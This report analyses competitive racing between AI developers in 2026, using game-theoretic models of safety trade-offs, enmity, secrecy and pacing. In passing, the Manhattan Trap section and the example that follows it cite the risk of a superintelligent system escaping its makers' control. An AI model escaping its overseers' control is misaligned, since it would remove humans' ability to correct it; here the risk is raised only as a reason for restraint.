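# Racing Between AI Developers: Which Pairs Compete or Cooperate, and Why

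## What a race between AI developers is, and three explanations of restraint

An AI developer, or lab, is an organisation that trains its own large AI models. Frontier developers are those whose models are among the most capable. A race between developers is a contest in which each side gains by being earlier or ahead, but going faster reduces safety somewhat, because testing and safety research use time, staff and computing power that could otherwise go into a stronger model. Restraint means giving up speed or a release for the sake of safety when the developer could have gone ahead. Many people who run or work for these companies say they would go slower if their rivals did, which makes their restraint conditional. It is less clear whether that restraint depends on the relation between two particular companies, the general character of each company, or a pressure that affects all of them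 at once.

### Who is racing, and how close they are

The American field is small. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) divides it into companies that began with AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX) and technology giants that added them later (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). Gul describes the frontier as "largely a contest among just three companies": OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models come from its Google DeepMind laboratory.

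China has many more developers and no such clear leaders. Those best known abroad include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund's side project; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also build their own models, as do the electronics maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. Gul thinks these companies compete as hard with one another as with foreign rivals, which is a reason not to treat "China" as a single competitor.

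The leading AI developers have models with similar scores, and the lead changes hands. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, the closest Google had come to the lead since February. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, above the previous high of 169. Later that month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, described Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

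The order also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59) close behind. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of professional tasks but call it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor had a similar profile. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that it had a record score in mathematics but scored three points below an Anthropic model in software.

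Chinese developers are further back, though estimates of the gap vary. A September report by Mozilla, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put it at four months for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months and listed American export controls among the causes. The gap can be much wider on individual tests. In July, British and American government evaluators gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 32.2% on tests of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Computing power is even more unevenly divided. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart estimate that 72% of the world's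 AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

### What counts as racing

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, defines a technological race as a contest over a new technology in which whoever gets there first earns the most. A race can continue indefinitely, with companies trying to stay ahead of one another, and the changes of lead in autumn 2026 look more like that than like a sprint to one invention. The definition assumes an advantage in being first, as Askell and colleagues concede. Latecomers can sometimes do better by copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes, and companies then have less to gain from moving fast or from cutting corners to do so.

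Where being first is an advantage, one company trims its safety work to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others trim their safety work too. Each company ends up roughly where it started, but all of them are now building riskier systems. Askell and colleagues say that a company "cooperates" if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and "defects" if it does not. A company can cooperate in this sense and still compete for customers, researchers and scientific results. Restraint can also be partial. Pacing, a word that became common in 2026, means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

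### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It has two standard models of this kind of situation. In both, two developers each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer, with the row developer's first. They are invented, and only their ranking determines which game it is.

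In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing brings a developer 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is the better choice either way, so both developers race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone.

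The assurance game goes by the name of stag hunt as well, after a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A single change to the table produces it. The developer that races while its rival holds back now gets 2, where before it got 4:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

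A developer still does best by racing if its rival races, but it now does best by holding back if its rival holds back. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers hold back and one in which both race.

Let *p* be a developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Askell and colleagues treat restraint as rational when its expected payoff is higher than that of racing. In the assurance game, the expected payoff is 3*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so restraint is rational when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back also yields 3*p*, but racing yields 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always one point more. Greater trust in a rival can therefore make restraint rational in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma a developer races even when it is certain that its rival will not.

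Verification, a way for one party to check that another is really holding back, can be enough to end a race in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it helps only if something else, such as a fine or a broken contract, makes racing alone less attractive.

A developer that slows down alone loses in both tables. The two games differ only in what it would do if it knew that its rival had slowed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* was therefore too quick to call the developers' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies declared that no lab could slow down alone. An offer to slow down if others do sounds like the assurance game, but it is weak evidence, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when its rivals slow and so has good reason to make the same offer. Alex Bores,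 a New York legislator, voiced a similar suspicion in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He said that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to do the opposite of what they say in public, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits.

The most developed case for the assurance game concerns states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) consider a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. People who want to race assume that such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but argue that it is a reason for restraint. A system that powerful might provoke a nuclear-armed rival to attack before the system was finished, might escape its makers' control, and would give the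 few people in charge of it enormous domestic power. Winning alone would therefore be worse than nobody building it. They assign payoffs of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will.

They also show how a race can start anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it will build, because building carries the lower risk.

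Companies may have less reason than states to hold back. Askell and colleagues point out that much of the harm from an unsafe AI system falls on people who are neither its maker nor its customers. A company that races alone keeps the profits and bears a fraction of the damage, which raises its payoff back toward the 4 of the prisoner's dilemma. But companies deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish a rival's bad faith next time, and this repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Two developers may also be in both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This analysis treats restraint as a yes-or-no choice, which it seldom is, and assumes that each side can tell what the other has chosen.

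### Three explanations, and the pattern each would leave

Payoffs and trust can differ from one pair of developers to another. A company whose owners care little about accidents will find racing attractive whoever the rival is. Two front-runners a few weeks apart have more to gain from beating each other than from beating a company a year behind. A falling-out between founders can destroy trust between their two companies without affecting trust between other companies. A law with heavy fines lowers the payoff from racing for every developer.

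There are three explanations of why developers race or hold back. The first is each developer's general characteristics. A sender effect is a developer's tendency to race against rivals in general. A receiver effect is its tendency to provoke rivals in general to race against it, for instance because nobody believes its promises. The second explanation is the relationship within a pair. A pair effect is what remains in one developer's conduct toward another after subtracting the first developer's sender effect and the second's receiver effect, and it need not be mutual. The third is common pressure, a force that moves all developers at once, such as a shared danger, a law or a public scare.

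The following table is invented. Each row shows how hard one of four developers races against each of the other three, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 3 is the ordinary level.

| Developer | Sender effect: A races against anyone | Receiver effect: A provokes everyone | Pair effect: A and B are on bad terms | Common pressure on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B 8, C 8, D 8 | B 3, C 3, D 3 | B 8, C 3, D 3 | B 8, C 8, D 8 |
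| B | A 3, C 3, D 3 | A 8, C 3, D 3 | A 8, C 3, D 3 | A 8, C 8, D 8 |
| C | A 3, B 3, D 3 | A 8, B 3, D 3 | A 3, B 3, D 3 | A 8, B 8, D 8 |
| D | A 3, B 3, C 3 | A 8, B 3, C 3 | A 3, B 3, C 3 | A 8, B 8, C 8 |

An observer who sees only A and B racing hard against each other cannot tell whether they have a feud, are under a common pressure, or would race against anybody. The observer also needs to see how A and B treat C and D. Common pressure makes every entry in the table high in a single year, so it can be detected only by comparison with an earlier year in which the same entries were low, or with developers it did not reach. Real conduct would mix all of these patterns, and statisticians have methods for separating them in such a table.

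The table is hard to fill in because a company trains its main model at one speed, and every rival faces that same speed. Evidence about pairs therefore has to come from acts directed at particular companies, such as a release timed to spoil a competitor's launch, a promise that depends on named rivals, or a safety finding shared with one company and kept from another.

People in and around the industry already give confident but different answers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described a race between one pair of companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The employees who signed the July statement blamed "intense competitive pressure" and named no one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reason is the supposed character of a rival, which would force anyone competing with it to keep going.

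### Why the answer matters

If pair effects are large, the useful work is to improve particular relations by opening direct channels between two companies, setting up verification that both accept, and settling old quarrels. This is much more manageable for three front-runners, which form only three pairs, than for 22 developers (about as many as Gul names), which form 231.

If general characteristics matter most, talks between companies will achieve little. Attention should go instead to who owns the particular developer that races or provokes others, who can overrule its chief executive, and what it must pay when its systems do harm. A developer that alarms all the others could also calm them by showing them more of what it does, since Askell and colleagues expect rivals to trust a developer more when it is open about its intentions and actions.

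When developers are under a common pressure to race, rules that bind all of them work better than an agreement between two, because companies outside the agreement would keep exerting the pressure. Askell and colleagues describe regulation as either preventing companies from skimping on safety or making it expensive, whatever the companies think of one another. The AI leaders who asked governments in September 2026 to impose restraint across the field were assuming that they face this kind of pressure. Bessent objects that an American rule would not apply outside the United States.

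## Models of a single contest, and what changes when some rivals are more hostile than others

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game give each developer only two choices and leave out how much more it minds losing to some rivals than to others. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model safety as a sliding scale and hostility as a number. Several later models extend theirs or relax one of its assumptions.

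### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

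In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A team can add at most one point to its score by dropping all its precautions, so a larger μ means that capability matters more compared with skipping precautions. A weak team gains little from recklessness when μ is 10, but a reckless team beats almost any careful one when μ is 0.1.

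Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, because its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

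*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is more than 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each settle at a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% probability of disaster. Five teams each settle at 0.2, which raises the probability to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five each settle at 0.4.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability. Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so winning brings it at most *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Letting the leader win brings it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford this much safety and no more:

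*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is more than 1.

A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with enmity 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the rival's enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise this to 0.6, and if it is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. The number of teams is not in the formula, but it affects the likely size of the lead. With μ = 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. When enmity is 1, these are also the average safety levels, so the probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

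### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solve a case between these two, in which each team knows only its own capability. Its safety level is then its capability divided by *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, again with a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
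|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams do not know how capable they or their rivals are. Each team then has to choose one safety level for all the positions it might be in. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners on safety because it has little other hope of winning. If everyone's capability is public, a strong leader also cuts corners whenever another team is close behind.

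Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on μ and on enmity. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which happens only if all the others are weak too. Under openness, two close front-runners are enough to create danger. As capability becomes more important (higher μ), the danger falls as 1/μ*ⁿ* under secrecy, where *n* is the number of teams, but only as 1/μ under openness. At low μ and low enmity, openness can be safer, as it is for two teams with enmity 0.5. The only exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger also occurs under secrecy. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak at once.

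In the table, halving enmity (*e*) has exactly the same effect as doubling μ when teams know nothing or know everything, because only the ratio μ/*e* matters in those cases. Someone who saw only how careful the winner was therefore could not tell whether the teams were on bad terms or the technology they all share rewarded cutting corners, which is what μ describes.

### When one rival is more hostile than the others

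Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity. They mention in a footnote that enmity could differ between teams, but do not work out that case. The extension below, which has no published source, keeps their rules for a race in which everyone knows every team's capability and changes only the enmities.

Let Δ*ⱼ* be the leader's lead over rival *j*, and *eⱼ* that rival's enmity toward the leader. By the same argument as before, rival *j* has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ*ⱼ*/*eⱼ*. The leader has to meet this condition for every rival, so it sets its safety level to the smallest value of Δ*ⱼ*/*eⱼ*, or to 1 if every value is above 1.

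Suppose the runner-up is close behind but friendly, with Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.2. The ratio Δ/*e* is 1, so the leader could be completely safe if this were its only rival. A third team is further behind but hostile, with Δ = 0.4 and *e* = 1. Its ratio is 0.4, which forces the leader's safety down to 0.4 and raises the probability of disaster from zero to 60%. The runner-up's expected payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.32, even though the hostility is between the other two teams.

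One hostile relation can thus set the pace for everyone. This does not mean that uneven hostility is always worse than even hostility. Here are three ways of dividing the same total enmity between the two rivals:

| Enmity of the runner-up (0.2 behind) | Enmity of the third team (0.4 behind) | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Hostility does the most damage when it comes from a team close behind.

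The formula does not include the leader's own enmity toward its rivals. In equilibrium, any team that could overtake the leader would be less safe, so the leader prefers to win even if it has no enmity. A developer with good intentions toward everyone may still have to cut corners on safety because one rival strongly opposes its winning. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," Armstrong and colleagues write, but when enmities are unequal, it matters which team becomes friendlier. In the example, removing the runner-up's remaining enmity does not change the leader's safety, while halving the third team's enmity doubles it to 0.8.

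Because the leader in this example has only one safety level, it would seem to an outsider to be racing against everybody, although its relation with a single rival is the cause. The third team's hostility is also ambiguous, because it may resent this particular leader or whoever is in front. These two possibilities lead to different safety levels when the lead changes hands. Suppose the runner-up moves ahead, with the old leader 0.2 behind it (enmity 0.2) and the third team again 0.4 behind. If the third team resents any leader, the new leader's safety is still 0.4. If it resented the old leader in particular and has an enmity of only 0.2 toward the new one, safety rises to 1.

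This extension has the same weaknesses as the original model. It assumes that teams know exactly how capable their rivals are, that the team with the best score always wins, and that each team chooses its safety level once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that Armstrong and colleagues' race is static, so rivals cannot observe and respond to each other as it goes on.

### Luck, secrecy and the sources of enmity

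Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety, as before, but the better performer does not always win. State 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 1, a state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time. At *m* = 10 it wins 88% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

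When decisiveness is low, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, so both states remain careful. Danger generally rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. In their simulation, with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, the switch between the two comes at about *m* = 6. Two states that know they are evenly matched cut corners drastically when the smallest advantage decides the race, but they quickly become careful again once luck plays a larger part. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength has less reason to change its behaviour. Luck would probably also weaken the result for unequal enmities, since every rival would have some chance of winning and the leader's safety would no longer depend only on the most hostile one.

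Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. Frontier AI models largely fit that description, and public benchmarks reveal much of what released models can do. When enmity is high, they rank a highly decisive race with public capabilities as the most dangerous combination. But nobody has measured *m* for AI, and benchmark scores reveal little about models still in development.

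Emery-Xu and colleagues take their historical examples from four arms and space programmes. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. Rather than give up, the United States built missiles fast, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. This case shows the danger of secrecy when a state believes it is far behind. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the opposite problem, which is openness when the gap is small. The first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, and most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The four cases show how the mechanisms might work, but they were chosen as illustrations,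 and one case for each combination of secrecy and distance does not test them.

Enmity can come from an existing rivalry between two states, or from a technology so powerful that losing to anyone would be a serious setback. The American government overrode safety concerns about the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that it would have taken fewer risks if the other competitor had been Britain, and that difference would be a pair effect. Even bitter enemies have little reason to neglect safety when developing a new fighter jet, because the loser is only slightly worse off. A developer that comes to believe AI will decide the future of the world therefore gains "enmity" toward all its rivals without having quarrelled with any of them. This report calls that common pressure if the belief spreads to every developer, and a sender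 effect if only one holds it.

How much a rival cares about disasters also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. Among companies, an owner who cares little about accidents could similarly lead every competitor to choose less safety. This would be a receiver effect, although it would first appear as competitors treating some rivals differently from others.

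They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own precautions, since its rival can undo them, so both become less careful. Suppose neither state knows any capability, enmity is 0.9, and both contribute equally to overall safety. Each then chooses 55% of the safety level it would choose if only the winner's conduct counted, provided that level was below the maximum. Assuming that either side can cause a disaster is closer to the situation of AI developers, several of which train and release powerful models at the same time.

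Models differ on how the gap between rivals affects risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that deploy risky technologies, a laggard also holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If Stafford's model is right, dividing by distance understates the danger from a hostile developer that is far behind.

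### More rivals without more hostility

A race can become more dangerous even if its members' attitudes toward each other stay the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

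There is also a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explained in an article from her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. This fits the behaviour of executives who warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. The incentive is a form of common pressure because it depends only on knowing that others are racing, not on special distrust of any competitor.

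Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce that risk because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they see benefits in mergers in some circumstances. OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival under certain conditions would also reduce the number of competitors. In their model, one firm can sometimes slow the whole race by credibly committing to caution. This is more hopeful than the two-choice games, in which a developer that holds back alone always loses, because here a rival can respond by slowing down a little itself.

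In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competing firms may release AI too early when being first brings an advantage, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. But the firms may also enter too late, because each would rather learn from a rival's experiment than go first. A developer's delay is therefore weak evidence of restraint, since the developer may be waiting out of self-interest.

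*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest between firms. Only the contest obviously depends on who the rivals are.

### Unsafe habits that spread by imitation

The models so far assume that developers calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing well, so successful strategies spread through the population. Developers race in pairs through *W* steps toward a prize *B* and earn a smaller benefit at each step. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed *s* (no longer the safety level) but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. At each step, others may also discover its carelessness, and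 it then earns nothing for that step.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Measured per step and in units of *B*/*W*, two safe developers get 1/2 each. Two unsafe ones finish *s* times as fast and get (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each, so all developers are better off being safe if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − *p*)*s*, and leaves the other with nothing. Averaged over safe and unsafe opponents, safety is the more successful strategy only if 1/2 + 0 > (1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

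If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers cut corners and are better off for it. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that they develop safely. Between the two, they would all be better off if everyone developed safely, yet unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues want regulation only in this range. As the number of teams grows beyond two, the range expands until no level of danger keeps development safe, because at least one team is more likely to be reckless and win.

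The model also includes a conditional strategy, which starts out safe and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round. This is the closest the model comes to restraint that depends on the particular rival. In a short race it does not shift the thresholds, because one safe opening round against an unsafe opponent is enough to lose the prize. It does better in a long race, where the income from each step matters more than the final prize, and especially when carelessness is hard to detect. Promises to hold back if a rival does may therefore have least effect when developers believe the finish is near.

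Han and colleagues also say that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else and is a poor guide to what society should want. Imitation also describes a large population, like the 100 players in their main simulations, better than it describes three front-runners that study each other closely.

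### Developers on a network

Han and colleagues let any developer race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same game on a network, where each point is a developer and each line joins two that compete. Each developer races against all its neighbours and adds up its winnings. The program then picks a developer and one of its neighbours at random. The more the neighbour has earned relative to the developer, the more likely the developer is to copy the neighbour's strategy.

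On a square grid, where all developers have the same number of rivals, the results hardly differ from those without a network. They do change on the scale-free networks that Cimpeanu and colleagues use, in which most developers have few rivals and a handful, the hubs, have very many. In short races on these networks, unsafe behaviour becomes much rarer under conditions where everyone would gain from safety, although it does not vanish. The effect is stronger when a developer's rivals also tend to compete with one another.

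Hubs prefer safety in short races, and the payoffs suggest why. With *s* = 1.5, *p* = 0.5 and a prize of 100 per step, and ignoring the smaller benefits, a safe hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 50 from each, or 1,000 in all. If it turns unsafe, it earns 75 from each, or 1,500, but its success encourages its neighbours to copy it. Once they all have, it earns 37.5 from each, or 750. A hub that stays safe keeps earning 1,000, far more than its less connected neighbours can earn, so they copy its safety.

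Cimpeanu and colleagues then fix some developers permanently on the safe strategy, starting with the best connected. In short races, a few of these hubs can move most of the population toward safety. In long races, a single hub, 0.1% of the population, is usually enough to make every developer choose the safe strategy, even where more risk-taking would be beneficial in the model. The advantage of uneven ties depends on large companies profiting from having many rivals. It disappears when each developer's winnings are divided by its number of rivals, as they might be if every rivalry were costly to keep up.

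Uneven ties make this race safer, whereas one very hostile rival made the leader in the earlier example less safe. The two results do not conflict, because Cimpeanu and colleagues vary who competes with whom but keep all rivals equally hostile. Each developer also uses the same strategy against all its neighbours, so the model does not include developers that treat some rivals differently from others. A hub's influence comes from its position in the network. Three front-runners that all compete with one another have two ties each, so none is a hub. A hub is easier to imagine in the wider field, where a company such as Google competes in many markets and a specialised laboratory in only one or two.

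## Models in which rivals watch and answer each other

AI developers see each other's releases and, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, can speed up or slow down in response. A developer might therefore hold back because it expects its rivals to do the same, or to retaliate if it doesn't. Several models, most of them from 2026, show when these expectations are strong enough to slow a race.

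### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1, so a firm at full speed eventually passes it. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which such a disaster occurs, for instance 3% a year.

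Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its own profit by a proportion α and lowers its rival's by a proportion β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm always develops at full speed. A pacing firm also races while it is behind. If it is ahead, it may race a little further, but it then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. Once the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they advance at speed *g*. If they are level with each other but above the threshold, they wait for it, unless they are so far above it that the losses from waiting would exceed the benefits, in which case they race. Pacing therefore has to begin before capabilities get too far ahead of safety.

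Suppose the hazard is the same, λ, anywhere above the threshold, and the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. Let *r* be the rate at which they discount future profits. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year without danger, and each firm's future is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)] times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the chance of disaster works like an extra discount rate, and the future is worth 1/[*r* + λ − (α − β)]. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

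λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, this means a hazard of at least 2% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that this is also the lowest hazard at which pacing can be an equilibrium. Racing, however, remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes a higher cut-off, (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, that is 5%. With a discount rate of 8%, these invented numbers give the following results:

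| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.0 | 16.7 | Racing only |
| 3% | 14.3 | 16.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 10.0 | 16.7 | Pacing only |

The two cut-offs differ because a firm loses more profit by slowing down when its rival doesn't. With *g* = 0.5, giving up one unit of capability spares a firm at most two years above the threshold, which at a hazard of 3% is worth about 6% of its future profits. If its rival races, giving up that unit loses the firm about 10% of its profit, so it races too. If the rival also slows down, the loss is only about 4%, so slowing down is worthwhile.

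Between 2% and 5%, the firms are therefore in an assurance game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down against a rival that always races. Slowing down would earn it only 1.5% less than racing at once, but that is enough to rule it out. If the rival instead stops racing once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety.

The firms in the table never face a prisoner's dilemma. At a 1% hazard they race because racing makes them both richer. Wherever they would both gain from pacing, pacing is an equilibrium, because a firm that breaks away provokes its rival to race immediately and so gains no lead. But the firms count only their own profits. If a disaster also harms other people, society may want them to slow down at hazards well below 2%. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took those losses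 into account.

Faster safety research also makes pacing more likely. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cut-offs, to 1% and 2.5%, because racing then gains less ground over pacing. The hazard and the speed of safety research are the same for both firms, so changes in them act as common pressure. Both firms in the model also see exactly where the threshold is, so they can easily tell when to slow down. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, and one may honestly believe it is still below a threshold that its rival thinks it has crossed.

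### When a rival's work is hidden

Developers use some models internally that the public has not seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that each advance stays hidden for a fixed lag *L* before the firm releases it. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps because the rival can't go faster than full speed. This lasting lead can bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

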